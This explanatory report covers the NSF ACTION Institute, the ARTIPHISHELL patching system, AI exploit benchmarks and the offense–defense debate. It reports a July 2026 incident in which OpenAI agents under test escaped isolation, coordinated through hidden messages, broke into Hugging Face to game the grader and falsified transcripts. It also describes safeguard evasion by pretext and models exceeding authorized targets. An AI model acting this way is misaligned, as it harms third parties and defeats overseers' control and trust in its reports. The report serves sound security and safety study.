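# The NSF ACTION Institute and the debate over AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous cyber agents

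## What the ACTION Institute is and what its agents do

The NSF AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation, or ACTION Institute, is an American research center that develops AI programs to defend computer systems. The University of California, Santa Barbara leads it, and Giovanni Vigna, a computer science professor there, is its director. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced it in May 2023 as one of seven new AI institutes, and it scheduled its start for June 1, 2023. Its budget is $20 million over five years, according to Purdue University's *NSF funds institute to research AI-powered cybersecurity*. The NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM fund it.

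The ACTION Institute began with eleven institutions and now has twelve universities, including Purdue, UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Norfolk State, a historically Black university in Virginia. Dawn Song leads the Berkeley group, which also includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, according to CITRIS, a University of California research center. In June 2026, people from all twelve campuses met in Santa Barbara for the institute's third annual review, where they discussed plans for the fourth year. The three funders also attended.

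### Flaws, exploits and patches

Much of what follows concerns software flaws. For example, suppose a program reads a settings file and reserves 64 bytes of memory for a server name. It copies in the name without checking its length. A 200-byte name overwrites neighboring memory, which may hold data the program depends on.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone break the program's security. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to cause harm, such as a name whose extra bytes make the program run an attacker's commands. A patch removes the flaw by adding the length check. While the program's maintainers don't know about the flaw, it has no patch and is called a zero-day. A mitigation makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For example, many operating systems load programs at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite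 memory still has to guess which address to send the program to.

### The research plan

Many security products already use AI, but the institute argues that they tend to automate one task at a time in one part of a system, leaving staff to piece an attack together from many alerts. The university's launch article, Fernandez's *UC Santa Barbara to lead NSF-funded research institute* (2023), illustrates the problem with an imaginary city that runs its water and power by software. Intruders slip a flaw into a program that the city uses, then work their way inward by steps that each look like a glitch or an odd connection. Detectors that learned from known attacks raise no alarm. Eventually the intruders reach the controls and shut off both utilities. In a poster by Yeke, Yu and colleagues for GATE, a platform that the institute demonstrated at its 2026 review, a similar attack goes further,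 causing a power plant to explode and a water tank to overflow.

The institute proposes using what it calls intelligent security agents, AI programs that reason, learn and work with people on defensive tasks. Four lines of AI research, or "thrusts", are meant to give these agents the abilities they need.

The thrust on knowledge and reasoning concerns how an agent should store what it knows about a system so that it can keep learning for as long as it runs. In the imaginary city, it would have to know that an office program can reach the pumps. Research on human-agent interaction covers how experts pass on their knowledge and how to divide the work. Ambuj Singh, one of the Santa Barbara members, gives the example of an agent that shows an expert several options, with a model's estimates of the risks and rewards of each. A separate thrust covers groups of agents under attack, including how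 to measure what they can still do. João Hespanha, also at Santa Barbara, points out that protecting against one kind of attack can create a vulnerability to another, so a designer has to reason about how each agent's actions change the behavior of the rest.

The remaining AI thrust is game theory, the mathematics of opponents who each choose with the other's choices in mind. The ACTION Institute wants guarantees about how well a defense will detect attacks, and ways to deceive skilled attackers. As a simple example of a guarantee, a defender might be able to watch either the power controls or the water controls on a given day. An attack on the watched controls fails, while an attack on the unwatched ones does 3 units of damage if they control power and 1 if they control water. If the defender watches power with probability *p*, an attack on power does 3(1 − *p*) units of damage on average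 and an attack on water does *p*, and these are equal when *p* = 3/4. A defender who watches power three days in four, at random, therefore expects 3/4 of a unit of damage per attack wherever the attacker strikes, and no other schedule has a better worst case. Real networks have far more than two targets, and nobody knows an attacker's aims this exactly, so this is still research. Vigna compares the approach to a goalkeeper studying the other team and deciding where to concentrate.

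These abilities feed four security thrusts, which follow the course of an attack:

- **Vulnerability assessment** looks for flaws in the light of how a system's parts depend on one another.
- **Intrusion detection** aims at detectors that attackers cannot easily fool or tamper with. They are fragile for duller reasons too. At Georgia Tech in the summer of 2026, an ACTION Institute project designed a way to check whether a detection model will still work on a different network or at a later date, since many do not.
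- **Attribution** means working out who is behind an attack, including groups that cooperate. A paper by Vigna and others on tracing campaigns that inject malicious JavaScript into websites won an award at a security conference in November 2026, as the ACTION Institute reported.
- **Response and recovery** covers containing the damage, restoring service and learning from the episode.

### How much the agents do alone

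A scanner that only flags the unchecked copy in the settings program is a single-task tool. A fully autonomous cyber agent would find the flaw, write the patch and install it without anyone approving the steps. The intelligent security agent is meant to fall between the two, working across several stages of defense while people contribute knowledge and judgment.

Descriptions of the institute differ on where it falls on that scale. The NSF and the institute both describe agents that "cooperate with humans". The award abstract, which UC Santa Barbara reproduces, describes them as learning both on their own and with human experts. At the launch, Vigna spoke of autonomous agents that could identify an attack and the attacker, respond, and handle the recovery. He also told Christ, a reporter for the Santa Barbara station KEYT, that he hoped that within five to ten years people would be able to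 direct such agents much as they deal with other people. These statements would be consistent if a person set the goal and the agent chose the steps, but that leaves open which steps would need a person's consent.

### How ARTIPHISHELL works

ARTIPHISHELL, the best-known system with ties to the institute, is a cyber reasoning system, software that finds, confirms and patches vulnerabilities without human help. Shellphish, a hacking team that began at UC Santa Barbara in 2005, built it for the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team's entry involved professors and students from UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State and Purdue. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) describes more than sixty AI agents that work "without any human intervention". The contest required this autonomy, and in the final the systems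 ran on their own for about 143 hours.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of all seven finalists co-written by members of rival teams, gives the fullest account of the design. It counts 53 components in ARTIPHISHELL, a figure that may differ from other counts because of differences in what was counted.

To find flaws, the system relies heavily on fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for a crash. Programs that expect a strict file format reject most randomly altered inputs, so language models write short Python scripts that produce well-formed ones. A model also annotates the code under test so that the fuzzer can detect when it has reached an interesting new state, which no other finalist tried. Language models and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, also flag suspicious lines in the source code,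 and a weighted vote ranks them. The unchecked copy in the settings program would be among the flagged lines.

A nominated line may not contain a real flaw, so the next step is to try to make the program fail. One agent searches for an input that drives the program to the suspect line, and another shapes that input until it triggers the fault. Both can see which lines ran and can step through the program in a debugger. For the settings program, the input would be a file with an overlong name that causes a crash. The contest's term for such an input is a proof of vulnerability. It is less than an exploit, since a crash does not necessarily give anyone control. The fuzzers use failed attempts as starting points.

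Determining how many flaws caused a set of crashes is difficult. The contest included five overflows, much like the one in the example, in a single function of shadowsocks-libev, a tool for relaying internet traffic. They differed only by line number, and systems that grouped crashes by function counted them as one flaw.

Patching starts with a diagnosis, because a program may crash far from the mistake that caused it. A language-model agent looks for the cause, and a separate ranking combines crash statistics with other evidence. Two patch writers then propose fixes. One explores the code freely, while the other asks a model for a single answer based on a selection of relevant code. ARTIPHISHELL rebuilds the program with each candidate, reruns up to twenty crashing inputs per flaw and runs the project's own tests. A model reviews the fix for problems, and the fuzzers attack the patched program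 for five minutes. The system then waits at least an hour before submitting, in case one patch fixes several crashes.

The ACTION Institute calls the resulting patches "mathematically sound", but the checks that Zhang and colleagues describe are tests, which provide weaker assurance. In their own experiments with two general-purpose patching agents on the contest's flaws, between 38 and 46 percent of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

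### The August 2025 final

DARPA planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. The seven finalists together found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The institute still gives the share found as 77 percent, based on DARPA's first announcement, which put the number of planted flaws at 70 before the organizers corrected it.

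The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, although maintainers discovered and patched one of these in parallel. Later counts differ, and the total depends partly on what maintainers consider a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues after the contest, but that the projects don't treat some of these as security problems and that code changes had already fixed others.

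Shellphish came fifth of seven teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, with 135.89 points to the winner's 392.76, according to the scoreboard in program manager Carney's award presentation, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. It had the highest share of correct submissions, 94.83 percent. All eleven of its counted patches were right, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to patch. They also blame poor reliability for some of the low score. The team later reported several faults, including a misconfigured language-model budget, and the system spent about $2,900 of the $50,000 available for language models. Fifth place is therefore a poor measure of the techniques, though a defender who had to depend on such a system would care about the faults just as much as the techniques.

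The average time to submit a patch across all competing systems was 45 minutes. This figure probably doesn't describe ARTIPHISHELL, which has a built-in wait of an hour.

The ACTION Institute gives about $152 as the average cost of identifying and patching a vulnerability, but DARPA's original figure is $152 per competition task. Carney defines a task as a single success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle that links such results, so one patched flaw could take several tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Shellphish spent about $57,800 on computing and language models in the final. That is more than $5,000 for each of its eleven patches, though the money also covered everything else it produced. This may still be a fair price, given that bug bounties run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

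All of these results come from mid-2025 models. Zhang and colleagues note a jump in model ability in early 2026 and expect stronger models to allow simpler designs.

### What the system owes to the institute

The ACTION Institute says that its mission "served as the architectural blueprint" for ARTIPHISHELL, and Vigna, who advises Shellphish, calls the system a direct application of the institute's research. The two projects do share people and ideas, but "blueprint" probably claims too much, because the team had been building such systems for years. Seven years before the institute opened, the team's Mechanical Phish took third place in a contest for autonomous hacking systems (DARPA, 2016). In Purdue University's *Shellphish qualifies for AIxCC Final event with $2-million cash award* (2024), Antonio Bianchi, a team member at Purdue, traces many of the ideas to four other DARPA programs.

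The system's later development is closer to the institute's stated aim. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* describes Artiphishell, a startup run by Wil Gibbs, who co-led the team. Its product takes the warnings that a company's scanners already produce, tries to reproduce each flaw, and writes a patch where it succeeds. In one test it reproduced about 50 out of 1,000 warnings and left those for people to review. Gibbs wants evidence that people can rerun because language models' output can look right when it is wrong. The original code and that of the other six finalists are public in the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*, where attackers can read them as easily as defenders.

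ARTIPHISHELL is also not typical of the ACTION Institute's research. Only a few papers on the institute's publication list deal with finding flaws in code. Others cover prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that an AI model reads), keeping malware detectors current as malware changes, continual learning (teaching a model new things without losing the old), differential privacy, watermarks for AI text, and viral marketing. But student posters at the institute's 2026 review covered automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and institute researchers organized a workshop for December 2026 on AI agents in offensive and defensive operations.

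## Whether defensive agents can be separated from offensive ones

Before ARTIPHISHELL patches a flaw, it builds an input that makes the program fail. An attacker would want the same input. Security researchers call such knowledge and tools dual use because they help both attackers and defenders. Some stages of an agent's work are more dual use than others.

### From finding a flaw to patching it

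Finding the missing length check in the settings program helps attackers as much as defenders, because an attacker can exploit the flaw and a defender can fix it by adding the check. Proving that the flaw is exploitable also helps both. A maintainer with hundreds of crash reports needs to know which ones could let someone take control. A working exploit proves that a crash is one of them, but an attacker could use the same exploit unchanged.

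A defensive patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes, because the updated program differs from the old one where the flaw was. Many people go on running the old version, which can still be attacked. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much patches help an attacker. It gave AI agents old and updated versions of programs from 53 open-source projects, without the source code or any description of the flaw. Over 100 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 and produced a working exploit in 20. On a subset of 20 tasks, it exploited two with only the old version and five with both. Those numbers are small, but the transcripts also suggest that patches help. In 17 of the 26 successful runs by all models, the patch led the agent to the flaw it went on to exploit. The idea dates back to at least 2008, when Dawn Song, a co-author of *CyberBinGym*, co-wrote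 a paper on generating exploits automatically from patches.

A patch therefore protects the people who install it and, for a while, exposes those who don't. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in web encryption software, 3 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Agents that write patches faster than administrators install them could widen this gap, which is a reason to work on installation and recovery as well as on writing patches.

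AI companies try to separate the two uses by limiting what users can get from a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the version of Astra released in September 2026 reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write exploits that prove a flaw is real. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only results, such as a patch or a security alert, than when they can steer the model directly.

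Such rules don't change the model's underlying abilities, and they can hinder defenders. The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into an Anthropic model's safeguards while responding to a break-in in July 2026, and investigated with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI instead. A company can separate defensive outputs from offensive ones fairly well, but building an agent with only defensive skills is much harder.

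### The case for teaching agents to attack

Some researchers conclude that defenders should build attacking agents themselves. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case. Sophisticated exploits used to take experts a great deal of work, so attackers saved tailored attacks for valuable targets and rarely bothered with organizations that used obscure software. Agents remove much of that labor. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and check what they produce, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model can remove those protections. The paper therefore expects attackers to automate, and argues that defenders who only look for flaws won't know which ones attackers will use, or how. It concludes that defenders need agents that carry out realistic attacks in controlled settings so that they can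 prepare.

The economic part of this argument holds up well. An attack pays when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of trying. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 cost about $28 per task and exploited 20 of 100 tasks, or about $140 per working exploit. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt those 20 programs with standard protections, the model exploited only two. If the cost per task stayed the same and the model still failed the other 80 tasks, an exploit would cost about $1,400. To break in, the attacker would still have to find and reach someone running the old version. Even so, at these prices a shortage of skilled labor does little to protect obscure software.

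Zhuo and colleagues argue that frequent failures might not deter criminals from using these tools. They say phishing kits and earlier exploit tools were also unreliable at first, but attackers still benefited because they could use them at scale.

The argument that defenders must train their own such agents because attackers will have them is weaker. In February 2026 the paper described agents trained to discover zero-days as underexplored and urged researchers to develop them. By September, Astra had found and used two zero-days during a test in which it was told to exploit other flaws, and OpenAI was disclosing them to the maintainers. Without training a specialized agent, a defender with trusted access to a general-purpose model can now learn a lot about what attackers could do. Defenders still need good measurements, which the paper also calls for.

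### What ExploitGym measured

The most prominent measurement is *ExploitGym*, a May 2026 benchmark by Wang, Schiller and colleagues. It contains 898 real flaws that maintainers had already patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code on a test machine and retrieves a secret.

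To solve a task, the agent must both retrieve the secret and use the flaw it was given, which other AI agents check by reviewing the transcript. This rule suits defenders who want to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. The researchers ran the main tests with the companies' misuse filters off and the standard mitigations disabled, then reran each model's solved tasks with mitigations on.

| Model | Retrieved the secret | Solved with the given flaw | Share of 898 | Still solved with mitigations |
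|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

The solved count understates what the best models could do. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 90 more times, and Mythos Preview 69 more times, through a flaw other than the one they were studying. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Some tasks are also impossible, because a flaw may only let someone crash a program. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post, reports the benchmark designers' estimate that 60 to 70 percent of tasks are solvable with mitigations off. On that estimate, Mythos Preview solved 25 to 29 percent of the solvable tasks. Its count may be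 slightly too high, because only a Claude-based judge reviewed its runs, and in a comparison with human reviewers that judge wrongly passed 2 runs out of 58.

The mitigation results are the best evidence that defenders learn something from realistic attacks. Mitigations stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82 percent of GPT-5.5's. They were less effective in the browser engine, where 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits still worked, than in ordinary programs, where 25 of 107 did. A maintainer could hardly learn how well mitigations work from a tool that only finds flaws.

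With OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 solved none of the tasks. The filters blocked 88 percent of attempts before the agent took any action, and the remaining attempts never got past initial exploration. Wang and colleagues used ordinary, undisguised prompts for this test, so it provides little evidence about how the filters would handle someone who tried to disguise the request.

Scores have since risen. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran its own two models without a time limit, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from May. The grading may also differ, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's July version of the grader didn't check which flaw an agent had used. If the September runs used that version,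 Astra's score is better compared with the 23.4 percent of tasks on which GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret by any route, and the increase would still be large.

ExploitGym has personal ties to the ACTION Institute, but the May preprint doesn't credit the institute with funding it. Its authors include Song, whom the institute named in 2023 to lead its Berkeley team, and Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara, who also co-wrote the position paper and CyberBinGym. Guo works at the institute's lead university, which doesn't by itself make him a member. Academic researchers designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have employees among the authors, commented on the design, provided access to models and helped run some of the tests. Anthropic had a reason to take part because existing public exploit benchmarks had been too easy to measure what Mythos Preview could do.

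The institute is more directly connected to offensive research through the Workshop on Agentic AI in Offensive and Defensive Cyber Operations (AIDC'26), which its researchers organized for December 2026 in Los Angeles. The ACTION Institute's list of topics includes autonomous offensive operations, autonomous countermeasures, contests between models, and governance. Two Purdue professors chair the workshop with Kerri Pinos of Horizon3, a security company, and Vigna sits on the steering committee. The institute's researchers evidently don't think they can study defense alone, though the workshop doesn't show that the institute builds attacking agents.

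### Whether the research helps attackers

Publishing this kind of work could spread the tools and reduce the skill an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues accept that risk and note that a skilled attacker could finish an exploit that an agent had only partly built. Their benchmark, ExploitGym, could also help people train better attackers, because each task gives a clear result. Because an exploit either works or doesn't, Zhuo and colleagues recommend test environments for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Other researchers already use ExploitGym to develop attack systems. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes one that runs open-weight agents in parallel and tests them on the benchmark.

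Wang and colleagues defend their work by saying that their data came from public sources and that maintainers had patched every flaw before it was included. They also promise to withhold any new flaws until a patch exists or the standard 90 days have passed. The point about patches is weaker than it sounds because systems often stay unpatched for months or years, a premise of CyberBinGym, by several of the same researchers. A better defense is that ExploitGym gives an agent an input that triggers the flaw and leaves the hard part, writing the exploit, to the agent.

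So far, that hard part has held back people limited to open-weight models. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 solved 4 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. In CyberBinGym, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot triggered the flaw in 64 of 100 programs and exploited none. This limit probably won't last. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

To limit the danger, Zhuo and colleagues propose that developers measure each model's offensive skill and restrict its release accordingly. Attacking agents would stay inside isolated, audited test networks with records that nobody can secretly alter. Developers would then use the results to train separate defensive agents and release only those.

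These proposals are hard to reconcile with the paper's argument elsewhere that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". If so, restricting one laboratory's agent won't keep similar agents from criminals. The restrictions could still have the smaller benefit of stopping defenders from adding to the problem. The paper also calls for defensive agents that detect flaws and work out their causes, and both abilities would be useful to an attacker.

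### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case for offensive research depends on keeping it in "controlled settings", and in July 2026 one such setting failed. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment that OpenAI (2026) called "highly isolated". The models reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20.

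METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had at first said they were trying to get the test's solutions. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass them. They believed the grader would check which flaw they had used, but it didn't, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

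The benchmark created some of the conditions for this. ExploitGym contains impossible tasks, and its designers can't always tell which they are. Of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. But the standard instructions allow agents to exploit only the given flaw, and nothing in them encourages attacking another company. Jingxuan He, an ExploitGym co-author, told Bloomberg that the team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built in a check for them. In his experience, earlier models had cheated only inside the test environment.

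OpenAI's handling of the test accounts for more of what went wrong. The company had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed.

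The incident shows a problem for the position paper's plan, because defenders learn most from the strongest attacker with its safeguards off, and that agent is also the most likely to escape its confinement. It doesn't show that controlled settings can't work, since OpenAI left out precautions it already had. Records of what happened may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

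Training may help keep agents within their authorized targets. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood.

Jingxuan He wants developers to go further and give formal guarantees that an AI system cannot attack their software. Current research practice falls far short of that. For CyberBinGym, published four months after the break-in, Wijayadi and colleagues again ran models with safeguards disabled. They restricted outside connections, much as the ExploitGym team had done in May, and reviewed the transcripts by hand to reject results obtained by cheating. Because this review takes place after the run, it can catch a false score but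 cannot stop an agent from leaving the test environment.

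## How the director, AI companies and governments judge the risk

Attackers and defenders use much the same skills, so a lot depends on which side a technology helps more over a given period. This is called the offense–defense balance. People who seem to disagree about it may have different periods in mind, since AI could favor attackers over the next year and defenders over the next decade. Vigna, Anthropic and the main Western cyber agencies all describe roughly the same order of events, in which a period of danger comes before better defense. They differ more on how long the danger will last and what would shorten it.

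### The National Academies consultation

Vigna gave his view in June 2026 in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a short study he wrote with Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University and Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research. The National Academies are private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science. The press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), names Vigna as the ACTION Institute's director, but a family fund paid for the study, which gives its authors' views rather than the institute's. The study's terms of reference rule out formal recommendations.

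The authors expect attackers to benefit first because AI shortens their work more than it shortens defenders' work. An attacker needs only one way in, and AI can reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws, write an exploit and compose a convincing phishing email. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches across every system they own without breaking anything.

Suppose a flaw becomes public. An attacker needs ten days to write an exploit, while a company needs two days to write a patch and 28 to test and install it, so the company is open to attack for 20 days. Now suppose AI makes writing both the exploit and the patch ten times faster. The exploit takes one day and the whole repair takes 28.2, so the company is open to attack for just over 27 days, even though AI helped both sides equally. If testing and installation also became ten times faster, the company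 would be open to attack for two days.

That last case is close to what the authors hope for in the long run. Under what they call continuous defense-in-depth, AI systems would constantly search for flaws, patch them, watch for intruders and respond to incidents, all using one current picture of the network. Defenders can see inside their own systems far better than attackers can, so the authors think this advantage would be hard to copy. They say it depends on sustained investment and incentives. Bliss warns that without incentives tied to security, companies will keep focusing more on new capabilities.

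A calculation shows how the same technology could help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which is 100*p*(1 − *p*) on average. When both find 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use. That number rises to 25 when both find half, then falls to about 1 when both find 99 percent. Slow patching would delay the fall.

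The authors give no date for the change, calling it only a challenge for the "next several years". They also say there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. That weakens their forecast, which rests more on reasoning about how the work is organized than on measured results.

This forecast is gloomier than the institute's 2023 launch statements, which focused on what agents would do for defenders. The long-term outlook has hardly changed, since continuous defense largely overlaps with the institute's security thrusts, but the 2026 text adds a dangerous period before it.

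### Anthropic's case for a head start

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview two months earlier, on April 7. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. It turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to produce an exploit overnight and had one by morning. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not specific training, and those improvements also made the model better at patching.

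Carlini and colleagues put more weight than Vigna and his co-authors on what AI companies do. They write that attackers could have the advantage in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". In the long run they expect defenders to benefit more, as happened with fuzzing. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but large fuzzing projects now protect much of the open-source software that people rely on. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because fuzzers only find crashes, while Mythos Preview can also write exploits.

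Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could fix their software before similar models spread. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models.

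Since then the arrangement has widened into trusted access, in which vetted security researchers get a model with some misuse safeguards removed. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, followed in November. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, in Anthropic's own tests, the model was better at finding flaws and escaped from test environments less often.

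OpenAI has taken a similar course, introducing a version of GPT-5.5 for security research in May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes organizations register before they can use the models most capable of exploits. OpenAI expects open models to catch up with its July agents soon, so registration can only delay wider access to these capabilities.

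### What governments have said

The heads of cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning in the same week as the National Academies study. Its best-known line, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is "The timeline is not years, it is months."

It isn't clear what the agencies expect to happen within months. In the preceding sentence, they predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. CyberScoop took the line to mean that the public would have advanced hacking models within the year. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users. Both readings are plausible, but the agencies wrote neither.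 They make the more modest claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

They recommend conventional remedies to organizations, such as connecting fewer systems to the outside, patching faster, dealing with unsupported software, limiting who can log in to what, and rehearsing for a breach. They also urge defenders to use AI, which they expect to improve defense "over time". They don't ask for restrictions on models.

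The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a February briefing for the US Congress, describes agents that could let less sophisticated criminals attack on a large scale, and agents that could respond before such an attack spreads. It takes no position on whether attackers or defenders will gain more. One of its questions for Congress is whether AI companies should have to submit models for government testing before release, as some do voluntarily.

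The briefing's main example of a real attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations worldwide and got past the model's safeguards by claiming to work for a security company running authorized tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the removal of data.

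The Congressional Research Service calls this the first documented attack orchestrated by AI, but adds that some researchers doubt it was as autonomous or successful as Anthropic reported. Outsiders can't easily check the percentage Anthropic gave because it comes from the company's own records. Still, the case shows one benefit of keeping a model closed. Anthropic could catch the hackers because they were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have been monitoring them.

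### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting a closed model helps most until an open-weight model can do the same things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates how long that takes by finding older closed models with similar scores. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

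AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-guarded company, but they are still useful for comparing models. A full network run cost about $46 with the open model, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 has cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 and safeguards that allow it to help write exploits. In its full assessment, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

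In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave a newer estimate in *Open-weight models*, putting the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the lag has grown. The lag may also change. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

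### What defenders did with the time

A lag of six to seven months from April 7 ends between early October and early November. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows how far repairs to open-source software had progressed by November 2. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws over twelve months. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, most of them without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629 of those reported, or 12 percent.

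That percentage is a little unfair to the maintainers, because many of the reports were recent. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who follows the project for the security company VulnCheck, found about 2,300 reports in Anthropic's public ledger in early September. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from those earlier reports, the share would be only 27 percent. Patching is also slow. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity wrote, so maintainers added 208 over the next eight weeks or so, about 26 a week. At that rate, the 4,458 reports without a patch in November would take more than three years to clear, though some will turn out to be mistaken or not worth fixing.

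Maintainers may patch serious flaws faster. In May, Anthropic said that these flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But that average can include only patched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

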